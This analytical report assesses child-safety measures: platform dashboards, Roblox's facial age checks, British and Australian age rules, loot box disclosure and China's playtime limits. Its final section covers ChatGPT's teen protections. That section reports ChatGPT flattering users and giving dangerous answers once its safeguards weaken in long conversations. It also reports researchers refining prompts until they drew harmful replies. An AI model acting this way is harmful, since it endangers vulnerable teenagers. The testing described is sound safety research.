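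Meta's own research, Project MYST, has the same problem. The study became public at a trial in Los Angeles in 2026. Meta and the University of Chicago surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents and found no association between parental supervision and how attentive teenagers were to their own social media use. The American Bazaar describes this as supervision and time limits having "little impact", which is too strong because a survey can't separate the effect of supervision from parents' reasons for supervising. The study also covered supervision in general rather than Instagram's dashboard.

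Still, the result is a bad sign for the dashboards. If involved parents are more likely to supervise, and involvement helps, supervised teenagers should have done better even if the controls had no effect. Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction* reports that the study also found that teenagers who had been through stressful events were more likely to struggle to moderate their use. Some of those events, such as a divorce or a death in the family, leave parents with less time to supervise.

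According to Parent Zone, several studies found that parental controls either made no difference, because children got round them, or did harm by causing conflict and damaging trust. Snapchat's dashboard, which shows parents their child's contacts but hides messages, may do less damage than one that shows everything, but it also gives parents less information to act on.

Meta could get much better evidence without taking a protection away from anyone. It could send a prompt about supervision to a random half of parents, then compare problems among all the teenagers in both groups, including those whose parents ignored the prompt. Involved parents would be about equally common in both groups, so they wouldn't distort the result.

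The trial would need to be very large. If the prompt raised enrolment from 5% to 10%, and supervision cut the rate of serious problems from 10% to 5%, the overall rates in the two halves would differ by only a quarter of a percentage point. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 200,000 teenagers in each half. Outside researchers would struggle to recruit that many, but Instagram could do it easily.

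### Satisfied parents and everyone else

The companies argue that dashboards serve the families that want them, and that those families are pleased with them. YouTube reports that 84% of parents who have used its supervised accounts say the tools give them confidence. Snap's managing director in Australia and New Zealand told Mediaweek that Family Center was easy to use and prompted important conversations between parents and teenagers. Both claims may be true, and a tool that helps a minority of families can be worth building.

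But user satisfaction figures leave out families that never signed up. Snap reported about 200,000 parents linked to 400,000 teenagers. If 84% of those parents were satisfied, their children would make up about 0.56% of teenagers on the service. Parents who choose a tool are also more likely than others to approve of it, and their confidence could be a risk if it leads them to check less often.

The share of teenagers under supervision matters most when companies offer dashboards as an alternative to stronger rules. In July 2025, Meta's head of child safety, Ravi Sinha, told a group of Australian parent influencers that Instagram's supervision tools protect children better than a ban on social media for under-16s, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Meta's Global Playbook for Fighting Child Safety Laws* (2026). Sinha was concerned that a ban would push teenagers towards less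 safe services. That is a reasonable objection to a ban, but it isn't evidence that supervision works better, especially as Meta hasn't published how many teenagers are supervised as a share of its teenage users.

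## Age checks for chat on Roblox

Most families never set up a parental dashboard, so protections that depend on one leave most children out. In January 2026, Roblox, an online platform where people play games made by other users, instead turned off chat for everyone who had not completed an age check, usually a facial scan. By the end of September, 64% of its daily users had completed one. However, the age estimates from these scans are probably too imprecise to sort teenagers reliably into the age bands that determine who may chat with whom.

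### The lawsuits and the fixes

Roblox accepts children from the age of five. Critics accuse it of failing to protect them from grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them (Biometric Update, *Roblox to make age assurance for chat mandatory as of January 2026*). When Roblox introduced age checks for chat, it faced lawsuits over child safety and a growing number of age-verification laws (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In early 2026 it settled with some US states and was negotiating with others, and it set aside $57 million for these cases (Roblox, *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter*, 2026). Nevada's settlement was $12 million (Outlook Respawn, *Roblox Bets on Safety and Adults Over User Volume*, 2026).

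Roblox added new parental controls in late 2024. By November 2025, children under 13 needed a parent's permission to chat outside games. But Roblox still relied on the birthday that users gave when they signed up, so a child could get around the rule by giving a false one.

Roblox announced a facial age check in July 2025. In November, it let users complete the check voluntarily and set dates for making it compulsory (Roblox, 2025). From early December, users in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands had to complete the check to chat. Roblox extended the requirement to the rest of the world in January 2026 (*A New Era of Safety*, 2026).

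In April, Roblox (2026) announced two types of account based on age, which it introduced in four countries in May and worldwide in June. Roblox Kids, for ages 5 to 8, offers only games with the two mildest content ratings and has chat off by default. Roblox Select, for ages 9 to 15, adds games with moderate ratings and allows chat with users of a similar age. Users who haven't taken the age check can play only a restricted set of games and can't chat. Before under-16s can play a game, its creator must verify their own identity, and Roblox reviews how older users play it.

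In March 2026 Roblox also launched software that scans whole scenes in games while people play them, including text, avatars and objects. It shuts down about 5,000 running copies of games a day for breaking Roblox's rules. That suggests the problem is large, but the figure doesn't measure how much the software misses.

### From a selfie to an age band

To take the check, a user records a video selfie. Software from an outside company, Persona, estimates the user's age from it, and Roblox says it deletes the images immediately afterwards. Roblox then puts the account in an age band, which decides whom the user can chat with. In a reply to Ofcom, Roblox set out the rules for text chat inside games:

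| Age band | Chat at the start | Whom they can chat with, besides trusted friends |
|---|---|---|
| Under 9 | Off; a parent can turn it on | Under-13s |
| 9–12 | On, but one-to-one messages are off | Under-16s |
| 13–15 | On | Ages 9–17 |
| 16–17 | On | Ages 13–24 |
| 18 and over | On | Ages 16 and over |

By default, the system separates adults from children under 16 but not from older minors. A 16-year-old can chat with a 24-year-old stranger. The system also lets a nine-year-old chat with a 15-year-old. The last two rows appear to conflict, because adults over 24 can chat with 16-year-olds, but 16-year-olds can't chat with adults over 24. Presumably the stricter limit applies.

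The trusted friends feature makes an exception to the age limits on chat for people who know each other, such as siblings of different ages. Families need something like it, but an adult could also use it to chat with a child they have persuaded to describe them as a friend.

### How many users the estimates misplace

Roblox gives one figure for accuracy, a mean absolute error of 1.4 years for users under 18. This is the average gap between estimated and true age, whether the estimate is too high or too low, and it comes from tests by Britain's Age Check Certification Scheme. Because it is an average over all minors, it doesn't measure how many of them are placed in the wrong age group.

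A simplified example gives an idea. Take 3,000 users aged 13 to 15, with their ages spread evenly across those three years. Suppose every estimate is wrong by exactly 1.4 years, too high for half of them and too low for the other half. A high estimate moves a user into an older band only if they are within 1.4 years of turning 16, which is true of 47% of the 1,500 users with high estimates:

1,500 × 1.4 ÷ 3 = 700

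By the same reasoning, 700 users with low estimates end up in a younger band. That leaves 1,600 of the 3,000, or 53%, in the right band.

Real errors vary in size. If they follow a bell curve with the same average, Roblox would put about 22% of users in a band that is too old and 22% in one that is too young, instead of 23% each. The band for 16- and 17-year-olds is only two years wide, so the same error would misplace more than half of them. These estimates assume that Roblox relies only on the scan. It has started to also use other evidence, such as what users play, whom they know and what they buy, which may reduce the errors.

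The 700 users with estimates of 16 or over could chat with strangers aged up to 24. Since June, such an estimate also gives a user a standard account, which allows access to every game except those for adults. Users wrongly placed in a younger age band face less danger, but they may lose contact with friends.

Placing an adult in a children's age band is a more serious error, because an adult whom the software takes for 15 can chat with nine-year-olds. The 1.4-year figure covers only minors, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. A 30-year-old who isn't trying to trick the software is unlikely to pass for 15, but an 18-year-old would pass if the software underestimated their age by a little over two years.

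Roblox acknowledges that the check makes mistakes and lets users correct them. Adults can redo the check once or show an identity document, and a parent can correct a child's age once through the parental controls. But people will mostly report the errors that inconvenience them. A 13-year-old classed as an adult has little reason to report the mistake, and an adult who wants to reach children has no reason to report being classed as a child.

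If someone in a child's age band behaves like an adult, Roblox may ask for another age check. It also uses behaviour to detect people who borrow an account or share a device, which it acknowledges are ways around the rules. If someone sold or lent a checked account, it would keep its age band until Roblox detected the new user from their behaviour.

Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rejects estimating age from users' behaviour as a way to enforce a minimum age, because this works only after a child has used the service for some time. On Roblox, an adult could contact children during that time.

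The 1.4-year figure measures only accuracy, and an age check needs other qualities too. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that European Union guidelines list accuracy separately from reliability (consistent performance outside the laboratory) and robustness (resistance to people who try to cheat).

### Completion, chat and company results

Between spring and the end of September 2026, the share of daily users who had completed an age check rose from 51% to 64% worldwide and from 65% to 75% in the United States. In Australia it rose from 70% to 80%; the earlier figure comes from a call with investors (Roblox, 2026). Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) reports that more than 80% of daily users aged 13 to 17 had completed a check. This figure is less certain because Roblox has to assume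 the ages of people it hasn't checked.

Children who ignore Roblox's age check cannot chat, so a low completion rate would not leave them exposed as low adoption of Take a Break did. Coverage is therefore close to complete, and the protection depends on how many users the check puts in the wrong age group and how many get around it.

The checks also prevent many people from chatting with anyone. In September, 36% of daily users, or about 50 million people, had not completed one, though some probably never wanted to chat. Roblox told investors that a smaller share of users now communicated, and that there was less chat even for those who had passed. It also blamed the checks for slower sign-ups.

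Roblox's growth has since reversed. Its *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported 151.5 million daily users and $1.92 billion in bookings, which are roughly its sales before accounting adjustments. A year later it had 138 million daily users, down 9%, and bookings were down 12%. The effect of the age checks can't be separated from those of Russia's ban on the platform in December 2025, changes to how Roblox recommends games, and two hugely popular games that had inflated the earlier figures.

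Roblox kept the age checks even though it lowered its forecast for 2026 because of what it called "safety headwinds". Instagram's managers, by contrast, refused to turn on a break reminder by default because they feared people would use the app less. Roblox's lower forecast suggests that the checks changed how people use the platform, but it is not evidence that fewer children were groomed.

Ofcom says it wrote to Roblox and five other services in March 2026 to ask what the age checks had achieved and how much they would reduce risk. Roblox replied that it had only recently introduced them and was "currently assessing its overall impact in use". It also argued that British law did not specifically require it to use highly effective age checks, so its own were voluntary. In May, Ofcom (2026) announced that Roblox, Snap and Meta would adopt further measures against grooming.

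Roblox could partly answer Ofcom's question with data it already has. The checks became mandatory in three countries about a month before the others, so Roblox could compare grooming reports from those countries in December 2025 with reports from similar countries. One month may contain too few cases for a firm result, but the comparison would be more informative than completion rates.

### How British children get past age checks

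Britain has required many services to check ages since July 2025, and surveys there give some idea of how often children bypass the checks. Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 (sample size from Euronews, 2026). About 46% said age checks were easy to bypass, 17% said they were difficult, and 32% said they had bypassed one. Among parents, 26% said they had allowed it.

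Results from other surveys vary widely. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), which the British government commissioned, found that 39% of 11- to 17-year-olds had got past a check and another 14% had tried and failed. But in an Ofcom survey described in PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*, 5% of respondents said they had done so and 16% thought they could.

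Much of the gap probably comes from what each survey counts as a check. BMG Research included tick boxes and requests for a birthday, which more than half of children had encountered, while only 26% had encountered a facial scan. The Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* makes a similar point about the Internet Matters survey, in which the most common way around age checks was giving a false birthday, used by 13% of children. The association represents companies that sell age checks, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that a false birthday gets a child past a question about age and not past a scan.

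By a rough estimate from BMG Research's figures, one in 18 children who had encountered a facial scan had got past a check with a disguise or an altered image. About 24% of all children had got past a check by pretending to be someone else, and 6% of that group, or about 1.4% of all children, said they had used one of these methods. The estimate is far below 39%, but the true share could be higher, since some children won't admit to it and others used another person's identity document.

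Children also have less reason to cheat on Roblox than on most services. Instagram doesn't allow 12-year-olds to have accounts, whereas Roblox lets them chat with other children. A 12-year-old who passes for 16 on Roblox can no longer chat with most friends of their own age. An adult who wants to reach children has a reason to pass for a child, and surveys of children can't measure how often adults do this.

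Bypassing an age check may expose children to the kind of contact Roblox is trying to prevent. Among children who had bypassed a check and had recently been approached by an unknown adult, 29% said they were approached only after the bypass. This doesn't prove that the bypass caused the contact, because children who evade checks may also take more risks generally.

Some checks fail, however well they recognise faces, because a service applies them only in some places. About 10% of children had used tools that change their apparent location, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), to avoid a check. Ofcom estimates that daily use of VPN apps in Britain doubled to about 1.5 million after the new duties began, then fell to 900,000 by November. These figures, like the earlier one for VPN sign-ups, include both children and adults. Roblox points out that changing location doesn't get around its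 check, because it requires the check everywhere.

Ofcom concludes that highly effective age checks work "when implemented properly", but that no single method eliminates the risk that users will get around it. *Online Safety*, by the law firm RPC, reports that services completed 69 million checks in the second half of 2025. It also notes that Ofcom did not set out to reach a final verdict on effectiveness, so the regulator's endorsement is weaker than it sounds. The government nevertheless plans to rely on such checks to keep under-16s off social media from 2027.

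### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Meta says the rule affected 1.5 million teenagers' accounts in its first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. The figure is for accounts rather than children, and one teenager may have several accounts or open another after losing one.

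eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, has better evidence from a two-year study that surveyed more than 4,000 people, as The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) reports. Three months after the rule began, the share of children with accounts had fallen from 52% to 42%, but more than eight in ten teenagers still used social media, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026).

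If both figures describe the same children, at least 38% were using social media without an account of their own. Some platforms let people watch without signing in, and children can borrow an account. A child who does either may lose the protections of a teen account, so a fall in account ownership could make some children less safe.

Tuoi Tre News' *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that the regulator blames platforms for failing to introduce effective age checks. A survey by the research company Pureprofile supports this. Only 31% of children had ever faced a facial scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). The scans performed badly by the children's own account, but the larger problem was that most children never faced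 one.

Australia's government compares its social media ban to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is fair in that a law can be useful without stopping everyone, and account ownership fell by about a fifth. But a drinking age depends on shops and bars asking for proof of age, and most of these children had not had an age scan.

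### Where children go instead

BMG Research found that 37% of British children had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check. About half of those children were looking for online games, and 38% for chat or messaging apps. In Pureprofile's survey, some Australian under-16s had switched to Discord or YouTube Kids. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that almost 22% of children were using Pinterest, but that their use of AI chatbots had not changed significantly.

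A similar shift could undermine Roblox's checks, since two people who meet in a game can keep talking on another app, where Roblox's age bands don't apply. Roblox tries to prevent this by restricting links to other sites and blocking attempts to share personal details, except between trusted friends. Those filters have to identify what a message means, which Instagram's bullying tools failed to do.

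## Loot box labels and playtime limits in video games

Roblox required users to complete an age check before chatting, but for loot boxes, which are purchases with random contents, game companies only promised to add labels, publish the odds and get parents' consent. A 2024 audit found no leading iPhone game that had clearly done all three. Disclosure is more common in South Korea, where the law requires it and regulators fine companies. China limited minors' playing time by law, but the largest study of those limits could not distinguish children from adults, so it is weak evidence of whether the limits worked.

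### Battlefront II and the industry's promises

A player who buys a loot box learns what is in it only after paying. It may hold a costume, a weapon or a footballer for a virtual team. Many games sell loot boxes for an in-game currency, which players buy with real money.

Loot boxes became a public scandal in November 2017, when Electronic Arts (EA) was about to release *Star Wars Battlefront II*. The game's loot boxes could contain upgrades that gave players an advantage over others, and players calculated that unlocking Darth Vader through play alone could take about 40 hours. In response, EA switched off in-game purchases just before the release. When it brought them back in 2018, players could no longer buy an advantage.

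EA had removed the risky function from one game. The wider industry kept selling loot boxes and offered information about them:

- **Published odds.** By 2019, Apple's App Store and other platforms required games to show the chance of getting each reward.
- **A label.** In April 2020 the main age-rating bodies in North America and Europe, the ESRB and PEGI, introduced the words "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". The label reached Google's app store in February 2022. It did not affect a game's age rating.
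- **The UK principles.** In July 2023 the British trade body, Ukie, published 11 principles and gave companies a year to adopt them. They repeated the first two promises and added a new one, that under-18s should not be able to buy loot boxes without a parent's consent or knowledge.

In 2022, the British government decided not to extend gambling law to loot boxes. It convened the group that wrote the industry's loot box principles, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) describes that group as a private industry initiative. The principles are voluntary, although they overlap with some legal duties. Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, has ruled that a store listing breaks its rules if it doesn't mention loot boxes, but no similar ruling backs the promise about parental consent.

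### The missing label on Google Play

Leon Xiao, a legal scholar who studies video games, has led most of the audits. For *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023), he drew 100 games at random from 173 in which earlier studies had found loot boxes. In January 2023, 29 of the 100 carried a loot box label on Google Play. He played the other 71 for up to an hour each and found loot boxes in all of them.

The International Age Rating Coalition, which runs ratings for Google's store, replied that only games submitted since February 2022 needed the label. It admitted fault in three cases. The 71% figure is therefore a good measure of how often the store failed to inform parents, but it overstates how many companies broke the rules.

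The exemption for older games matters because those games dominate the market. Of the 50 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain in January 2024, 41 had loot boxes, and 40 of those were still in the top 100 six months later.

### How British games followed their own industry's rules

Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, checked compliance with the three promises in the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain. They used lists from January 2024 and 18 July 2024, the day the one-year grace period ended. They spent an hour on each game, opening as much of its shop as they could, and gave their age as 17 if the game asked.

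| Games with loot boxes that | January 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| asked for a parent's consent to buy them | 0 of 74 | 0 of 70 |
| mentioned them on the store page | 8 of 83 (9.6%) | 19 of 81 (23.5%) |
| gave odds for at least one loot box | 49 of 83 (59.0%) | 51 of 81 (63.0%) |
| gave odds for every loot box found | 11 of 83 (13.3%) | 7 of 81 (8.6%) |

The first row leaves out games that blocked a 17-year-old from playing. If those count as complying with the consent rule, the July rate is 12.5%, but most of the blocks were easy to get past. For example, the *Coin Master* screen that asked players to confirm they were over 18 had only a "confirm" button.

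When games did disclose their odds, the disclosures were usually hard to find. Every mention on a store page was in the part of the description that appears only after the user taps "more", usually in the middle or near the end. Inside the games, players most often had to tap a small symbol, such as a question mark, to see the odds. Only 10 of the 81 games in July showed odds automatically or behind a button that clearly referred to them. One game gave the chances as "Very Low", "Low" and "Medium".

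The gap between 63.0% and 8.6% comes largely from how the audit defined a loot box. Many games gave odds for their main loot box but not for smaller purchases with a random element, and the audit counted both. It used Ukie's own definition, which is broad enough to cover a *Minecraft* world where defeated enemies drop random items. If players spend most of their money on the main loot boxes, 63.0% is closer to what they experience. That rate was no better than the 64% that Xiao and colleagues had found in 2021, before the principles existed.

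Ukie objected that the consent test left out Ask to Buy, an Apple parental control that sends a child's purchases to a parent for approval. The objection is partly valid, because a parent who refuses to buy the game currency also prevents the loot box purchase. But the request mentions only the currency, and a parent who approves some "gems" gets no second request when the child spends them on a loot box. The control also doesn't help when a child plays on a parent's phone, and one publisher's store page asked customers not to use it because it caused errors in the game.

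Ukie also questioned the researchers' motives, according to mobilegamer.biz. Xiao campaigns for stricter rules and has filed complaints against several of the companies, so he has a stake in the result. But he set his pass marks in advance and published his screenshots. Before the audit, he asked Ukie and the government what compliance rate they would consider acceptable, and neither would say.

### What happened after Xiao named the games

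In 2023 Xiao sent the rating bodies a list of 84 games on Google Play that lacked the loot box label. Within about a month, 77 of them had it.

The British principles produced a much weaker response. In June 2024 Xiao and Lund sent Ukie and the government their evidence on games that did not mention loot boxes or give full odds. When they checked again after the deadline, 11 of the 72 games that had not mentioned loot boxes had added a mention to their store page. None of the 70 that had failed to give full odds had added them. Ukie had warned that companies could face "severe fines" and removal from app stores, but all the games were still on sale.

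The difference is probably due to who could make the change. The rating coalition itself could add a label to a game's listing. Ukie can't edit a listing, fine a company or remove a game, so it depends on Apple, Google and the rating bodies to act, and their rules don't include the consent promise.

Complaints to regulators worked better in individual cases. After a complaint to the Dutch advertising regulator, the maker of *Rush Royale* disclosed the game's loot boxes and their odds before any ruling. In the July audit, 19 of the 68 games that researchers had studied before mentioned loot boxes on their store page, compared with none of the 13 games studied for the first time. If both groups disclosed at the same rate, the chance of finding none among the 13 would be only about 1%. Games that nobody has audited may therefore disclose loot boxes less often than the published rates suggest.

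### Odds under an enforced law

China requires games by law to publish loot box odds. In 2021, 95.6% of the top games with loot boxes there did so, compared with 64% in Britain, where only Apple's rule applied. The law may not explain the whole gap, because every game in China also needs a government licence, which gives publishers another reason to comply.

South Korea replaced voluntary disclosure of loot box odds with a legal duty in March 2024. Xiao and Park (2025), in *Better than Industry Self-Regulation*, found that 84.4% of the leading iPhone games with loot boxes there disclosed odds. That is 21 percentage points higher than even the more generous British figure of 63.0%. Regulators have fined several companies for false or misleading odds. Shin & Kim's *South Korea is Expected to Tighten its Loot Box Probability Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that companies have also faced punitive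 damages since August 2025.

EA's behaviour is better evidence than a comparison of national averages, because it involves the same company under two sets of rules. In Britain, its football app gave the chance of some rewards as "<1%", which satisfied the principles. Under the Korean law, EA had to publish more precise figures, such as 0.045%. If each box cost £1, a player would spend about £2,200 on average to get a reward with those odds, but a player who had read only "<1%" could reasonably have guessed £200.

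Loot box laws achieve much less when nobody enforces them. Belgium declared paid loot boxes illegal gambling in 2018, but in mid-2022, 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there still sold them. Australia has required higher age ratings for games with loot boxes since September 2024. A year later, the University of Sydney (2025) reported that 20% of the top 100 games on Apple's store and 48% on Google's had the wrong rating. *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations* (Huang, Xiao and Xiong, 2026) also reports poor compliance in Taiwan.

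In February 2026 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) gave mobile game companies three months to disclose loot boxes clearly in their store listings, according to Outlook Respawn. Under its *Enforcement Notice*, the ASA would begin monitoring on 26 May and then take "targeted enforcement action". The notice covers the presence of loot boxes but not their odds.

### Whether players and parents use the information

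Better compliance would help only if people noticed the information and acted on it. Xiao cites experiments by Garrett and colleagues, who concluded that the labels don't adequately warn people about loot box risks or inform their spending. The wording may be part of the reason. The rating bodies avoided the term "loot box" to avoid confusing parents, but parents can't tell from "random items" what their child will be paying for. Xiao adds that the label can't help once the child is playing, and suggests a setting that turns off loot box purchases, possibly by default.

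DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) summarises British government research, published on 4 December 2026, that surveyed about 2,500 children and 2,300 parents. About 45% of the children had paid for loot boxes. Parents generally knew about parental controls, but a third lacked even a basic understanding of loot boxes. A parent in that third could see the label and approve the purchase without giving informed consent.

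The survey alone can't show whether the principles reduced spending, but the companies' purchase records could. Xiao and Lund point out that the industry could easily have measured whether its protections work but never has.

The government concluded that the protections "have not been fully effective", a mild verdict given the audit's results. It agreed a four-point plan with the industry, covering age checks, awareness of risks, clearer information, and monitoring. *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the plan is due in late January 2027 and that the government will consider legislation if progress is too slow. The government made a similar threat in 2022. Ukie says changes to PEGI's age ratings in summer 2026 have already given parents clearer information.

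On 11 November 2026, the European Commission presented a stronger proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, which would stop games from selling loot boxes to under-18s, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026). The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on it, and any ban would depend on identifying which players are under 18. In the July 2024 audit, 39 of the 100 games asked for the player's age, and none checked the answer.

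### China's limits on playing time

In July 2017 Tencent, China's largest game company, limited how long children could play its hit *Honor of Kings*, which state media were attacking as harmful to the young. The government later imposed limits on the whole industry:

| Start | Set by | Limit for minors |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Tencent, for one game | One hour a day under 12, two hours from 12 to 17 |
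| November 2019 | National rule | 1.5 hours a day, or three on public holidays; no play from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. |
| September 2021 | National rule | One hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays |

The national playtime limits are meant to end the session, unlike TikTok's 60-minute prompt. Players must log in under their real names, so companies can look up their ages instead of asking for them. But each company has to identify its young players and end their sessions, and a child can avoid the limit by using an adult's account.

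*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested the 2019 rule with records of actual play instead of surveys. The records came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track their use. They covered 7 billion hours of play in China over 22 weeks, half before the rule and half after. They included 2.4 billion player profiles, more than China's population, so many players must have had several.

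The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. In an average week, 0.77% of profiles met that definition before the rule and 0.88% did afterwards. The odds of heavy play rose by 14%, but the researchers had decided in advance that only a doubling would matter in practice, so they did not conclude that the rule had backfired. Countries without such a rule, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden, had larger increases over the same weeks.

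Several further tests gave similar results. Average playing time rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. Among 10,000 profiles active in all 22 weeks, heavy play became somewhat more likely after the rule. Play did not fall in the weeks around the stricter 2021 rule either.

The main limitation is that Unity's data contained no ages. Tencent has reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If they made up the same share of heavy players in Unity's data, ending all heavy play by minors would have lowered the overall rate from 0.77% to about 0.72%. That drop is smaller than ordinary week-to-week variation, so the study could have missed it even if the rule had worked completely. The rule could have halved the overall rate only if minors were at least half of all heavy players.

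Zendle and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that the rule did not noticeably reduce heavy play among all players of these games. They also warn that Unity's customers are mostly small developers, who may be less able to check players' ages than Tencent. Some children may have moved from the large games to these smaller ones.

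From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and early morning. An analysis cited by Zendle and colleagues suggests that the ban did not reduce playing time. The analysis covered young people, but it relied on their own reports of how long they played.

### Tencent's figures and borrowed accounts

Tencent's results look far better. The company told investors that minors' share of playing time had fallen 89%, from 6.4% to 0.7%, by September 2021, the first month of the stricter rule. Its figures cover the large games that Unity's data mostly leave out.

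But Tencent can recognise minors only by the identity registered to the account, so it counts a boy playing on his grandmother's account as an adult. If total playing time stayed the same and half of the time that disappeared from minors' accounts moved to adults' accounts, minors' true share would be about 3.5%, and the real fall would be 45%.

Zendle and colleagues call shared logins a known loophole, but they could not measure how many children use it. They checked whether players responded to the 2019 rule by creating new accounts, and found that installations fell by about 7%. This is weak evidence against account borrowing, because a child who uses a grandmother's existing account doesn't need to create one.

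## ChatGPT's parental controls and teen mode

Like Tencent, OpenAI can mistake a child for an adult, because a teenager who gives ChatGPT an adult birthday starts in the adult version. The company added parental controls in September 2025, age prediction in January 2026 and a teen mode in August 2026. In tests that autumn, the teen mode reliably refused sexual roleplay and generally withheld dangerous instructions, but it was much less reliable at alerting parents. It never switched on for test accounts with an adult birthday, even after testers wrote that they were 13.

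### The Raine lawsuit and long conversations

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to *OpenAIs new open-source prompts take aim at sexual content for teens* (2026), they blamed lax safety policies and ChatGPT's tendency to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, counts seven lawsuits over psychological harm from ChatGPT in 2025.

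That August, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. Each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so a long history can lead the model to stray from its training. ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but give a dangerous answer many messages later.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that several leading chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted answers to a single clear message about mental health, but did much worse in long conversations like those teenagers really have.

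Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one such reply would be about 10% over ten replies and 63% over a hundred.

OpenAI soon reported large improvements in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares the model in use in August 2025 with a version from October. On difficult conversations about mental health, the score for acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93%. On emotional reliance, where a user depends on the chatbot in place of other people, it rose from 51% to 98%. OpenAI builds these tests from cases its models handle badly, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users get a bad reply.

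Some later progress was lost. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the models that ChatGPT began using on 6 August 2026, includes tests in which software plays a difficult user and reacts to each reply. In conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of one new model's replies broke the rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the new model anyway, and said that trials with real users had shown no such increase. Those trials offer some reassurance about the average user, but a teenager in crisis may behave more like the simulated user.

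### How the three fixes work

The parental controls introduced in September 2025 require a parent to link their account to the teenager's. The teenager has to agree and can end the link at any time. Once the accounts are linked, the parent can control features such as memory and set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says parents cannot read the teenager's conversations.

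Parents learn about a dangerous conversation only if OpenAI's systems flag it and send an alert by email, text message or phone notification. The alerts originally covered suicide, self-harm and violence. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August 2026, and they began working on 10 September.

Age prediction is for teenagers who haven't given their real age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals the software uses: account age, the times of day a user is active, patterns of use and the stated birthday. The current version may also consider the general topics a user discusses. If the software classifies a user as probably under 18, it applies the teen protections. An adult can remove them by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, the company that also handles Roblox's facial scans.

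ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, combines these protections and adds others. It runs on the same models as the adult version, with different settings and instructions. A filter for sensitive content is on by default, and the teenager can't turn it off. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also promises break reminders and homework help that guides students through a problem before giving the answer. It says the chatbot should not "encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness".

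Teenagers without a linked parent still get the content filter, but nobody receives an alert about them, and they have to set any Quiet Hours themselves. Someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in has no account to link. The age-prediction signals OpenAI describes also come from an account, so the system would have little information for estimating that person's age.

OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't include the number of families that have linked accounts. If 1% of teenage users had linked accounts, slightly more than Snapchat and Discord had achieved by early 2024, alerts would not cover the other 99%, however well the detection worked.

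### The early tests

Before any of these fixes, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested how ChatGPT responded to teenagers asking about drugs, alcohol and suicide. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that a savvy teenager could get around its safeguards. At that time, ChatGPT did not check age or parental consent.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) tested the parental controls in seven risk areas. The researchers used AI to write prompts in a child's voice and refine each one until it drew a bad answer or had failed 15 times. People then entered the prompts on a child's account while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox.

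Physical harm triggered alerts most often, and pornography and health questions triggered some. Privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware triggered none. OpenAI had never promised alerts about fraud or malware, so the lack of alerts is more a limit of the system than a fault in it. The researchers worry that parents may take a lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong. Alerting parents about more subjects would reduce that risk but would also expose more of a teenager's private conversations.

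ChatGPT let through a smaller amount of harmful material than two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The researchers had refined their prompts against the current version, which should have put it at a disadvantage, and this strengthens the comparison. However, another OpenAI model judged most of the answers, and it may miss some of the same problems ChatGPT does. The researchers also didn't check their prompts against real children's messages.

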